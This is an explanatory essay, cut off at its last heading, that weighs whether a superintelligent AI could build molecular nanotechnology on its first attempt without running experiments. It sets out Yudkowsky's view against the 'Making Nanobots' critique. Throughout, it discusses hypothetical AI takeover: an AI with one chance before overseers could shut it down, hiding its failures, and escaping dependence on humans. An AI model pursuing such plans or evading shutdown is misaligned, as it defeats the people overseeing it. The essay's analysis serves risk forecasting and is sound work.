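# Can an AI carry out a high-stakes physical plan on its first attempt, without experiments?

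## What the question is and why forecasts turn on it

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a very capable system could design a new kind of machine that works the first time anyone builds it. They argue mostly about molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Suppose an AI has designed such a machine. Nobody has ever built one, and the AI gets only one chance because a failure would alert the people who could switch it off. Some people expect the machine to work, while others expect it to do nothing.

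Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, expects such a plan to work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), nanotechnology is his standard example of how a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could stop depending on people. A 2023 reply, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, argues that nobody yet knows enough about nanomachines to design one that copies itself and works on the first try. Somebody would have to measure how the parts behave together, build prototypes, report in detail how each one failed, and try again. That takes first-rate laboratories, which people run, so people who wanted to hold the AI back could probably do so for years.

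### The terms

A few words carry a lot of weight in this dispute, and both sides use them loosely.

First-attempt success means a complete system or plan works the first time someone uses it for real, no matter how much its parts were tested beforehand. A rocket that reaches orbit on its first flight counts, even if its engines were tested on the ground for years.

An experiment is any action someone takes on the physical world to learn how it behaves. Building a prototype to see whether it breaks is an experiment, and so is dipping a thermometer in a beaker, but reading somebody else's table of temperatures is not. Iteration means repeated rounds of trying something, seeing what fails and correcting it. A laboratory can experiment without iterating, for example by planning a thousand measurements in advance and running them all at once. Iteration is usually the slow part, because each round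 has to wait for the results of the one before.

A simulation is a computer model of a physical system, usually with approximations and often with constants fitted to measurements. Running a simulation is not an experiment, so an AI that only runs simulations has done no experiments of its own. But a good simulation normally relies on earlier experiments, so the AI may still depend heavily on other people's experimental work. Comparing a simulation's predictions with measurements of the real system is called validation. The self-driving car company Waymo has a very good driving simulator, and *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, attributes its quality to the tens of millions of miles of real driving that Waymo can compare it with.

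A proven component is a part whose behaviour engineers know from earlier use or testing in similar conditions. Computer chips are the usual example. *Making Nanobots* concedes that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board, have a factory make it, and stand a good chance that it works first time. Chips behave very predictably when used as specified. The essay argues that no such parts exist yet for nanomachines.

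### Three meanings of "without experiments"

The phrase can describe three quite different situations, and people slide between them inside a single argument.

In the strictest sense, "without experiments" means that nobody has ever run any, so the AI has no published human measurements to use. In a looser sense, the AI runs no experiments itself but may read everything people have ever measured. In the loosest sense, somebody tests the parts, but the complete machine goes untested until its first real use.

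In his book *Radical Abundance*, Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise molecular nanotechnology, points out that engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of medium-carbon steel in a table, or pull a sample in a testing machine until it snaps, rather than calculating it. Once they have that one measured number, they can use it to calculate designs for any number of bridges. A commenter quotes Drexler's passage under *Making Nanobots*.

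If nobody had ever run an experiment, an engineer designing a bridge would have no table of steel strengths. The engineer would have to calculate the steel's strength from first principles, that is, from basic physical laws without fitting to measurements of the steel. But people learned those laws from experiments, so the engineer would lack them too, and could only guess at a design or not build the bridge.

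If the only rule is that the engineer may not experiment personally, the job becomes routine. The engineer looks up the material in a handbook, does the calculations, and adds some design margin (extra strength to cover whatever the designer does not know). This works only for materials in the handbook. If the supplier offers a new alloy that isn't listed, the engineer can try to estimate its strength from similar alloys, but eventually somebody has to test a sample.

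If the only restriction is that nobody may test the complete bridge, the steelworks can test samples of the new alloy and the engineer can design from the results. The first bridge built of that alloy is then the one people walk across. Engineers routinely work this way, but sample tests can miss problems that appear only in the whole structure, such as the deck swaying under a crowd.

So the same bridge is hopeless, routine or normally fine, depending on which rule applies. The nanotechnology dispute has the same ambiguity. *Making Nanobots* relies at one point on the claim that even a very intelligent AI cannot design a nanobot from no data. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because an AI with an internet connection has an enormous amount of data. The claim that divides people comes later, in the comments, where the essay's author writes that the necessary data does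 not exist anywhere. On this view, new molecular machinery is like a footbridge made of an alloy that isn't in the handbook. It requires measurements of those specific molecules, and reading about other molecules is no substitute.

Those who argue that thought can replace practice also sometimes confuse succeeding on the first attempt with doing without experiments. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the same forum, argues that practical experience helps only by revealing the structure of some part of the world, so anyone who already knows that structure can skip the practice. It ends with a superintelligence mastering even nanotechnology on the first try. When challenged in the comments, its author says more modestly that someone could build a rocket right on the first try, without full-scale prototypes, by running small-scale experiments and experiments that don't involve rockets.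 This example supports first-attempt success for the whole rocket, but it still relies on experiments.

A critic in the same thread uses pinball as an analogy. No AI could play a particular worn table at expert level from a photograph alone, because the photograph does not show the dents in the surface or the flaws in the bumpers. But the AI would not need the thousands of games that a human player needs. It could roll a ball over the whole surface from several directions, film it, and bounce a few shots off each bumper. Both sides now accept that somebody has to find out what the table is like, and that there are quicker ways to do it than endless play. They still disagree about whether existing data describes the nanotechnology equivalent of that table well enough, which is a question about chemistry and physics more than about the nature of intelligence.

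### Why forecasts depend on the answer

*Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability*, a post from May 2023, separates what physics allows a superintelligence to do from how much time, data and experimentation it would need to do it. Two forecasters can agree that self-copying machines are possible but disagree by decades about when an AI might have them. The post calls this kind of disagreement a probable crux for people's views on AI risk, meaning that if they changed their minds about it, their conclusions would change too.

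If thinking can replace experiments, an AI that can out-think everybody would gain physical power about as fast as it could order materials and get someone to assemble them. People would see very little beforehand, because the hard part would happen inside a data centre. The AI's builders would also have had only one chance to give it safe goals, which is why Yudkowsky stresses the "first critical try" so heavily.

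If thinking alone is not enough, the AI needs laboratories, materials, and people or robots to do the work, and it has to wait for results. Prototypes fail, and someone might notice each failure and ask about it. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), discuss a milder version of this problem with today's AI products, such as self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for the product to encounter real-world failures it can learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

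*Making Nanobots* concludes from the delay that if people can withhold the experiments, they can study AIs much more capable than themselves, find out what is wrong with them and fix the next one. This is sensible advice if an AI needs those experiments, but terrible advice otherwise. The author partly concedes this in the comments, and suggests keeping AI out of biotechnology labs for now and setting up a worldwide warning system around the technologies that a takeover would need. Such a system monitors experiments, so it would not help against a plan that requires none.

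Even if an AI needs experiments, people won't necessarily have time to react. A commenter under *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* describes the disagreement as whether a superintelligence could compress 500 years of research and development into five weeks or into 50 years. Both scenarios involve experiments, but five weeks would give people almost no warning. People might also see the activity and not act on it. A commenter under *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability* doubts that people would raise the alarm even if an AI had to build whole factories.

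Forecasts of AI's effects vary widely, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in October 2025. At one extreme, some forecasters expect an AI to become vastly smarter than people rather suddenly and to have drastic effects on the physical world straight away, with nanotechnology as the classic example. At the other, some expect the world of 2050 to have a slightly larger population and somewhat better medicine. Others, in between, expect the same extreme technologies as the first group, but only after intermediate stages. Disagreement about the need for experiments explains much of the difference between the first group and the middle one, but not the whole range of forecasts, because economists and futurists also read the history of growth differently.

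Few people have tried to measure that distance. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AIs will get but hardly at all about how difficult any particular technology is to develop. It quotes Cotra's forecast that molecular nanotechnology, or something equally extreme, would probably follow a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts working on inventions. A figure like "a year or two" depends on an assumption about experiments, whether or not the forecaster stated it.

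Some forecasts don't depend on this question. An AI that gained power by manipulating people and institutions would not need to build a new machine, and *Making Nanobots* concedes that there are probably far easier ways to kill people than nanotechnology. But it argues that those routes would leave the AI either dependent on humans or without anyone to maintain its power supply and hardware.

### Proofs and physical tests

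By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has solved since September. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

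A proof checker can verify a theorem without experiments, because if each step of the proof follows, the theorem is true whatever the physical world is like. Whether a machine works also depends on physical facts. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 in November 2026 points out that a theory can be mathematically consistent and describe a coherent universe other than ours. For example, a computer could prove that a footbridge will carry 200 people if its steel obeys certain equations, but not that the steel in the yard obeys them.

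The two kinds of checking also differ in time and expense, which affects how an AI can search. When checking is fast and nearly free, an AI can produce huge numbers of candidates and discard almost all of them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and gives the researcher only part of the information they wanted. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws the same contrast. A promising catalyst found by an AI's computer search remains unproven until a chemist makes and measures it, and even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow. General AI models also lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and never fully write down.

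Experiments already seem to be a growing bottleneck for working scientists. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may have over-represented heavy users of AI. It also describes people using today's tools, which is a fairly different situation from a superintelligence choosing its own tests.

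It is unclear how far the mathematical results carry over to physical plans. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI acknowledges that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The proofs make it hard to argue that an AI could never out-reason the best human experts on a hard problem. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could get a machine with no proven components to work without testing it first.

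### The three views

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that better thinking can replace most experiments. The opposing view is that an untested design for a really new technology will fail on first use, however intelligent its designer. Others think that experiments will still be necessary, but that a capable AI would need fewer of them and run them faster. On this third view, forecasters have to estimate how long the experiments would delay the AI.

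## The view that reasoning can replace most experiments

Yudkowsky thinks that people waste most of the evidence they already have, and that a better mind could therefore learn far more from it. In 2008 he turned this idea into a short story, *That Alien Message*.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Each second a single star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and people suspect that the sequence is a binary message. The sequence stops after a month and a half, at about 4.2 million bits. The bits form a grid that resembles a picture, but nobody knows what it shows. After years of work, two main theories are left. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it comes from a cellular automaton, a simple program in which the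 cells of a grid change according to fixed rules.

Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to refute the automaton theory. After the third grid, physicists have to rework their equations for how the objects move. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expected.

These people live in a computer simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent and are trying to teach them to say "rock". Humanity works out the aliens' physics and psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet, and is building machines in their world before they suspect anything. This takes three days in the aliens' world, which is half a billion years inside the simulation. Humanity represents the AI, and the aliens represent real people.

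Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

A story can't be evidence that reasoning can replace most experiments, since its author decides which theory is true. This one is also less extreme than it first looks, because the people in it have plenty of experimental data, even though they didn't collect it. They wait decades for more grids, and later they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. They also get half a billion years to think in three of the aliens' days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. When Yudkowsky and Soares write about real machines, they discuss minds running 10,000 times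 faster than ours. Such a mind could still do 82 years of thinking in three days.

### How many bits it takes

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the question splits the remaining possibilities evenly, the answer removes half of them. Finding the correct one among N equally likely hypotheses therefore takes log₂ N bits, the number of times you have to halve N to reach one.

In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates how much evidence it takes to single out one of 100 million hypotheses. It takes about 27 bits, because 2^27 is about 134 million. A 20-bit test, which a wrong hypothesis passes about one time in a million, would leave around a hundred candidates.

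Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one bit to the evidence needed to single out the right one. A trillion hypotheses need 40 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store five letters of text, and a short video contains millions of bits. If every bit were useful, there would always be enough evidence, and only the ability to interpret it would be scarce.

But as Yudkowsky himself says, a bit provides information about a quantity only if the two are correlated, and a repeated message adds nothing new. If a chemist wants to know which of 1,024 equally likely shapes a new molecule takes, a terabyte of traffic footage would be no practical help, but ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no measurements of the molecule would identify the shape.

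Most real clues lie somewhere in between. A clue that points to the right answer of a yes-or-no question 51 percent of the time provides about 0.0003 bits of information. Roughly 3,500 independent clues of that quality make up one bit, and 35,000 would settle the chemist's question. People would throw such clues away, but a very fast and patient mind could add them up. It would still have to know how each clue relates to the molecule, and working that out could take more computing power than anyone has. Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's theoretical ideal, weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, favouring the simpler ones, and would need infinite computing power.

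*Making Nanobots* argues that the necessary data doesn't exist, and compares new molecular machinery to particle physics. Physicists need accelerators to find out how matter behaves at high energies, and noise from other measurements doesn't help. The arithmetic can't show whether this view or Yudkowsky's is right, because it gives the number of bits an AI needs but not whether anybody has already collected them.

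### Six ways to avoid waiting

In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding that thought has limits. They imagine a shopper who spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster, and no car could get it below an hour. Similarly, a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for experiments.

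They then argue that the waiting can be shortened too. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human, one day in the laboratory would feel like 27 years. It would have good reason to spend some of that time looking for ways to avoid the next wait, and they list six such ways.

The easiest way to avoid a new experiment is to find the answer in old observations. Astronomers already knew that Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, so general relativity could pass a test on that orbit without any new measurement. The first test on new data came with the solar eclipse of 1919. (Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait was eight years, but Einstein finished the theory in 1915, four years before the eclipse.) They also mention AI systems that learn to control robots purely in simulation, although those simulators are built using earlier measurements.

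If the old data are not enough, a faster test may be possible. Einstein predicted that gravity stretches light towards the red end of the spectrum, and in 1911 he suggested looking for the effect in light from the Sun. Astronomers were still arguing over their results in the 1930s, according to the historian David Kaiser in *Secret Clocks* (2026). In 1959 and 1960, Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the effect inside a 22-metre tower at Harvard. Their quick test replaced a slow one, but it relied on a technique from nuclear physics that was new at the time, so nobody could have carried it out in 1911, even if Einstein had thought of it.

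An AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. The supplement has no example, but suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a paint will last ten years outdoors. Instead of waiting, it puts painted panels under strong lamps for a few weeks. If each panel gives the right answer only 60 percent of the time, one panel is nearly worthless, but the majority verdict of 101 panels is right about 98 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent. If the lamps fail to reproduce some effect of real weather, all 101 panels will be wrong together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more panels won't fix it.

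Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest combining several tests and working out the separate results afterwards, which makes sense if thinking takes less time and effort than testing. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 bottles of medicine is contaminated. A technician can number the bottles in binary, using ten digits for each, and mix ten pools, the first from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. The technician can then test all ten pools at the same time, and the pattern of positive results gives the number of the contaminated bottle. This takes ten tests instead of a thousand, as log₂ N predicts. But the method depends on knowing roughly what kind of answer to expect, because if two bottles are contaminated, the pattern can point to a third one that is fine.

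An AI could also use better equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that instead of ordering many drugs separately from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium that makes them all, though getting the bacterium to work would presumably take experiments. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which they say finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and mapped most of the genome in its last two years, thanks to improved methods and equipment. The project still took thirteen years, but it shows how much faster research can go once people have improved the tools.

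Their last suggestion is that an AI could skip the test altogether by building a device that would function whichever of its ten best guesses about how the world works is correct.

### What happened with the GPS clocks

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this last method with the Global Positioning System (GPS). A GPS receiver finds its position by comparing time signals from several satellites. An accuracy of about a metre requires the satellites' clocks to agree to within three billionths of a second. Relativity predicts that a clock in a GPS orbit runs slightly faster than the same clock on the ground. Kaiser writes that if engineers ignored relativity, positions would drift by more than 11 kilometres a day. According to the supplement, the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

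That story is not quite accurate. The satellite, NTS-2, launched in June 1977 with two caesium atomic clocks, which may be where the story comes from. But Buisson, Easton and McCaskill report in *Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS-2 Satellite* (1978) that it took its signal from only one of them. The engineers had also installed a device that could shift the clock rate by the amount relativity predicted, and controllers could turn it on from the ground.

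The engineers left the correction off for 25 days and found that the clock ran 442.5 parts per trillion faster than a ground clock. The prediction was 445. They then switched the correction on. Kaiser writes that on later satellites, engineers set the correction before launch.

The real history still supports part of the argument. The engineers launched before settling whether the correction was necessary, and their satellite could have worked either way. But they did run an experiment once the satellite was in orbit, and they acted on the result. This is feedback during execution, or measuring how a plan is going while it runs and adjusting it. An AI could design a plan like that, but it would need time to take the measurements and some way to change the machine afterwards.

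The switch also covered only the possibilities the engineers had thought of. In *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, the physicist Neil Ashby recalls that people were unsure of the correction's size and even its sign. If the clock had behaved in an unexpected way, flipping the switch would not have fixed it, but the measurements would have shown the engineers that something was wrong.

### How much testing the authors still expect

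Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a figure for the delay that remains after all six methods. In another part of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they guess that inventing molecular nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase would not have to be very long. They say the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess, because they expect a superintelligence to win without nanotechnology.

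Yudkowsky and Soares make a larger concession when they discuss a design for an artificial red blood cell, which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out on paper in 1998. They think it quite plausible that Freitas's exact design wouldn't work, since a first idea for something so new and complex will almost certainly hit a problem somewhere. They answer that a thousand approaches can fail as long as one succeeds. That is a good reason to think somebody will eventually build such a thing, but a weaker reason to expect success on the first attempt, because the designer still has to find out which approach works. Yudkowsky and Soares are right if an AI can do that by reasoning alone, without building and testing some of the designs.

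### Fewer mistakes, fewer checks

Relativity proved reliable in the GPS project, but the people applying it made many mistakes. Some of them counted the same effect twice, Kaiser writes, and one batch of chips for ground receivers had a bug that stopped the relativity correction from working. The calculation for the early satellites also left out a term. Managers learned of this in the early 1980s, and according to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, they took eight years to change the specification.

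A commenter under *Making Nanobots* who shares many of Yudkowsky's intuitions thinks human sloppiness explains much of our need for experiments. People make so many reasoning errors that they have to keep checking their conclusions against the world, and a mind that made far fewer errors could reason much further between checks.

A lower error rate can make long calculations far more reliable. If an engineer makes an unnoticed mistake in one step out of a hundred, a 100-step calculation will be free of mistakes about 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step calculation almost never. With one mistake per million steps, the 1,000-step calculation will be free of mistakes 99.9 percent of the time. In mathematics, AI can already produce long proofs without mistakes when it has a proof checker to help.

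The commenter adds that such a mind could test its theories on data it already has. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story do this when they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a grid and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. This is a good way to catch a bad theory without a new experiment, provided the old data cover what the theory is about.

But experiments supply facts as well as catching mistakes. If the figure for the strength of a bridge's steel is wrong, careful reasoning can't make up for it. Another commenter in the thread points out that machine-learning systems tend to struggle with the last few percent of accuracy, and that the leftover errors would compound in a plan with only one attempt.

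The first commenter is not very confident either. They would rather not bet at even odds on whether a superintelligence could design working nanobots without running any experiments first, but if they had to, they would bet that it could.

### The argument from protein folding

Yudkowsky's own comment in the thread says that this kind of scepticism has done badly before, and gives protein folding as an example. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape used to take about a year and $100,000 of crystallography per protein, according to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview with AlphaFold's co-creator John Jumper.

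In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence would be able to predict at least some protein shapes. He considered this the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and he recalls people telling him it was incredibly unlikely. To be safe, he limited his claim to proteins chosen because they fold especially predictably. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of natural proteins so well that the organisers of the field's main contest called the problem essentially solved. Yudkowsky objects that the reasoning in *Making Nanobots* would have ruled out AlphaFold too.

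This is a fair warning against being too sure what an AI can't work out, but one case is a thin track record, and this one rests largely on Yudkowsky's memory of what people told him. The sympathetic commenter also remembers the old doubts, but had more trouble finding examples than expected. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than enthusiasts thought, and have tended to be wrong when they said it would never come. *Making Nanobots* claims that people could delay the technology for years by withholding experiments, not that it will never come. AlphaFold's success offers little evidence on whether such a delay is possible.

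AlphaFold also depended on experiments. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, which Yudkowsky mentions in his comment. Biologists have been filling this public collection since the 1970s, and by 2020 it held well over 100,000 measured structures. At $100,000 each, the laboratory work would have cost more than $10 billion. AlphaFold shows that an AI can get new answers from old data, but not that it could have managed without the data. Nobody has a comparable collection for the molecular machines that worry Yudkowsky, because nobody has built them.

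*Making Nanobots* replies that knowing a protein's shape is also different from knowing its function, which scientists understand much less well. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about designing proteins that would "fill specific functional roles", which is much harder than predicting how an existing protein folds.

Yudkowsky answers this point better than the one about the data. He argues that a designer can look for a few proteins that behave predictably and ignore the rest, whereas a biologist has to study the ones found in nature. *Making Nanobots* agrees that engineers work this way, but objects that finding reliable parts takes a lot of experimentation, as it did with transistors.

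Protein design has advanced since that exchange in 2023. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that deep learning has brought breakthroughs in protein engineering and opened a path to molecular machinery. This weakens the objection about function but does less to answer the objection about data, because the new design programs also learned from structures measured in laboratories.

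## The view that untested designs for new technology will fail

Someone can believe that an AI could out-think everybody and still think that a new kind of machine needs prototypes. Replying to a commenter's summary of *Making Nanobots*, the essay's author wrote that a shortage of computing power might be a problem too, but that the real difficulty is a lack of knowledge about the physical world. However intelligent an AI is, it can't find a fact in human records if nobody has recorded it.

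### Parts with no track record

A new circuit board often works the first time because the makers of its chips have already run thousands of experiments to measure how the chips behave, and have published the results in data sheets. The board's designer can rely on those numbers without needing to understand the physics inside the chips.

The designer of a molecular machine has no data sheets for its parts. A new molecular bearing might turn freely, stick, or react with the liquid around it. If the designer is wrong about the bearing, the machine could do nothing even if everything else is right.

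Living cells are a possible exception, since they already copy themselves and are known to work. The essay accepts this but argues that an AI would still have to get cells to communicate with each other, run software and connect back to it. Nobody has built anything like that, so most of the system would be new.

The author also claims that even 10,000 parallel attempts would not produce a working nanobot. This is a strong claim, because if each design had a one in 10,000 chance of working, and the designs failed independently, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one worked. But like the paint panels, the designs could all fail for the same reason, for instance if they all rely on two surfaces sliding past each other and the surfaces stick.

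An AI that saw this danger could vary the assumption from one design to the next. It might not need to be told which design had worked, because a self-copying machine that worked would multiply. But the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each yes-or-no question. Fourteen questions have 16,384 combinations, too many for 10,000 designs to cover one by one. So the author is probably right if success depends on dozens of unknown facts, but probably wrong if it depends on five or six.

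The essay limits its claim to 2023 and "at least several more years". It lists developments that could change its conclusion, including factories that can make new machines without retooling, capable humanoid robots, better biotechnology and more research on nanomachines. Robots and factories would let an AI run its own experiments, so they would weaken people's control without making experiments any less necessary. Research on nanomachines would supply some of the missing facts, and Drexler's account of recent progress in protein engineering suggests that it has already begun to do so.

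### Facts that left no trace

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym points out a separate obstacle. Someone who knows all the relevant laws of physics, and could somehow do the enormous calculations they require, may still not know enough about the particular object they are working with.

The electrical behaviour of a block of silicon depends on its temperature, on whether its atoms form a regular crystal, and on which impurities it contains. One phosphorus atom for every ten million silicon atoms can make silicon conduct more than a hundred thousand times better. An AI could know everything about silicon in general and still not know whether a particular block contains phosphorus. Somebody has to measure the block, or at least find out where it came from.

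In the physicist's other example, an AI has chatted with an employee for a week and tries to guess the employee's password on the first attempt. It learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. From the chat, the AI can probably work out the employee's age, native language and education. But the employee's parents adopted the cat from somebody who had already named it, and the chat contains practically nothing about that person's taste in names.

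The AI's best option is to guess the most popular cat name. If one cat in a hundred has that name, the guess will be right about 1 percent of the time, however long the AI thinks.

Probability theory sets an exact limit on how well an AI can guess an unknown fact F from all the available data D. The best possible guess is the answer f with the highest probability given the data, P(F = f | D), and that probability is its chance of being right. Better reasoning brings an AI closer to this limit but can't raise it. If the data are unrelated to the fact, P(F = f | D) = P(F = f), and the AI can do no better than someone who knows only how common each answer is.

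Information theory has a matching result, the data processing inequality. For any calculation g performed on the data D, I(F; g(D)) ≤ I(F; D), where I measures how much information one thing contains about another. A calculation can make information easier to use, but it can't add information about F that wasn't in the data.

Yudkowsky's idea of adding up thousands of weak clues is consistent with this, because weak clues are part of D. The disagreement is about how much information D contains, which people often judge badly. One of Yudkowsky's sympathisers in the *Making Nanobots* thread compares the essay's reasoning to someone in the 1500s declaring that nobody will ever know what the sun is made of, because nobody can go there to take samples.

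The comparison is a good one because sunlight did contain evidence of what the sun is made of. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that dark lines in the sun's spectrum match the colours that particular elements give off when heated. But they found the match by heating those elements in a laboratory, so people needed experiments to interpret evidence that had always been available.

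The cat's name and the behaviour of the molecular bearing are also different kinds of unknown. The name was a historical accident that no law of physics determines. The behaviour of a perfectly made bearing does follow from known laws, so an AI with enough computing power could calculate it without ever seeing one. The author's distinction between missing knowledge and missing computing power is therefore less clear than it looks. The need to measure an ideal machine depends on how good simulations can get, but some facts about a real machine, built from real materials by a particular workshop, are more like the cat's name because they depend on how the machine happened to be made.

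### Designing around the unknown

A designer doesn't always need the missing fact. Chip makers purify silicon until almost nothing else is left and then add the impurities they want, so they don't have to guess what was in the original block. Likewise, someone who has forgotten a password usually asks for a new one.

Drexler makes this argument elsewhere in *Radical Abundance*, where he writes that "scientists seek the unknown, while engineers avoid it". People built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Nobody understands perfectly how cracks grow in aluminium, but aircraft wings rarely break because engineers make them strong enough to survive the cracks and calculation errors they expect.

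He also compares a chain of collisions between pool balls with water flowing through a pipe. Each collision magnifies any small error in the aim. If the error grows tenfold each time, one the width of an atom becomes about a metre after ten collisions, so nobody can predict such a shot. The eddies in the pipe can be just as unpredictable, yet the tap delivers water reliably. An engineer who has a choice builds something like the pipe. Drexler's own plans for molecular manufacturing began with ways to keep the working space sealed and clean, so that fewer unpredictable things could happen inside.

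The best reply to the demand for complete knowledge is that an AI would need to understand only one molecular machine that works despite gaps in the AI's knowledge, rather than every possible machine. The AI could also give the machine several ways of doing the same job, or let it correct itself as it runs, as a commenter under the essay suggests.

But a safety margin only covers a quantity that the designer has thought of and can put limits on. London's Millennium Bridge was easily strong enough for the people who came when it opened in June 2000, but its designers hadn't allowed for the sideways push of the crowd's footsteps. The bridge swayed from side to side and closed two days after it opened.

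Drexler's examples also come from trades with long records of failure. Bridge builders who couldn't calculate stresses could look at earlier bridges, including those that had collapsed. Engineers know what cracks to expect in a wing because they have tested a great deal of aluminium. Drexler himself writes that the amount of knowledge needed depends on the design. His argument shows that incomplete science need not stop an engineer, but it can't establish that today's science is complete enough for a machine as unfamiliar as a nanobot.

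### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some of the knowledge an AI would need exists only in people's minds and manual skills. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can recognize a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study based on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. The designers told them that the work required judgement as well as documents and computer programs, and that newcomers acquired this judgement by working beside experienced colleagues for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped doing this work, much of the know-how would disappear, and anyone reviving it would have to reinvent part of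 it. Designers have some reason to stress how hard they are to replace. Still, if even this heavily documented field depended on apprenticeship, an AI that has read every published paper on a subject may lack much of what its practitioners know.

Failures are also poorly recorded. Dasey points out in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that thousands of failed experiments remain in laboratory notebooks while the successes get published. A chemist who reads only successful recipes doesn't learn which small changes would ruin them.

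Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the newest version of this argument. Reed thinks today's AI systems become good at what they can practise, but for most tasks their training data contain descriptions of the task and no record of anyone doing it. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the big exception, because the code people have posted online is the work itself.

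The usual answer is that future AIs will learn far more from each example. Reed replies that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

Polanyi's own example, face recognition, suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems. Computers now recognise faces very well because they learned from enormous numbers of photographs, although no one has written down how people do it. This fits Reed's distinction, since a labelled photograph records the result of recognising someone, whereas an essay about faces only describes them. With enough recordings of skilled technicians at work, an AI might learn a lot of their know-how without an apprenticeship, and it could also hire the technicians.

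No such shortcut exists for a machine that nobody has built, because no technicians skilled with it exist to film or hire. Someone has to develop the know-how for the first time, presumably by making mistakes.

Part of Reed's case doesn't apply to machines. Reed argues that nobody can simulate how a market will react to a new product, because there is no data on buyers' preferences until they start buying. Molecules, however, behave the same way whether or not anyone has observed them. The market argument applies better to the parts of a plan that depend on people. Reed spends weeks preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finds that the plan has usually failed within five minutes. An AI's plan to take power would also face opponents, unlike a machine design.

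### Thinking and waiting

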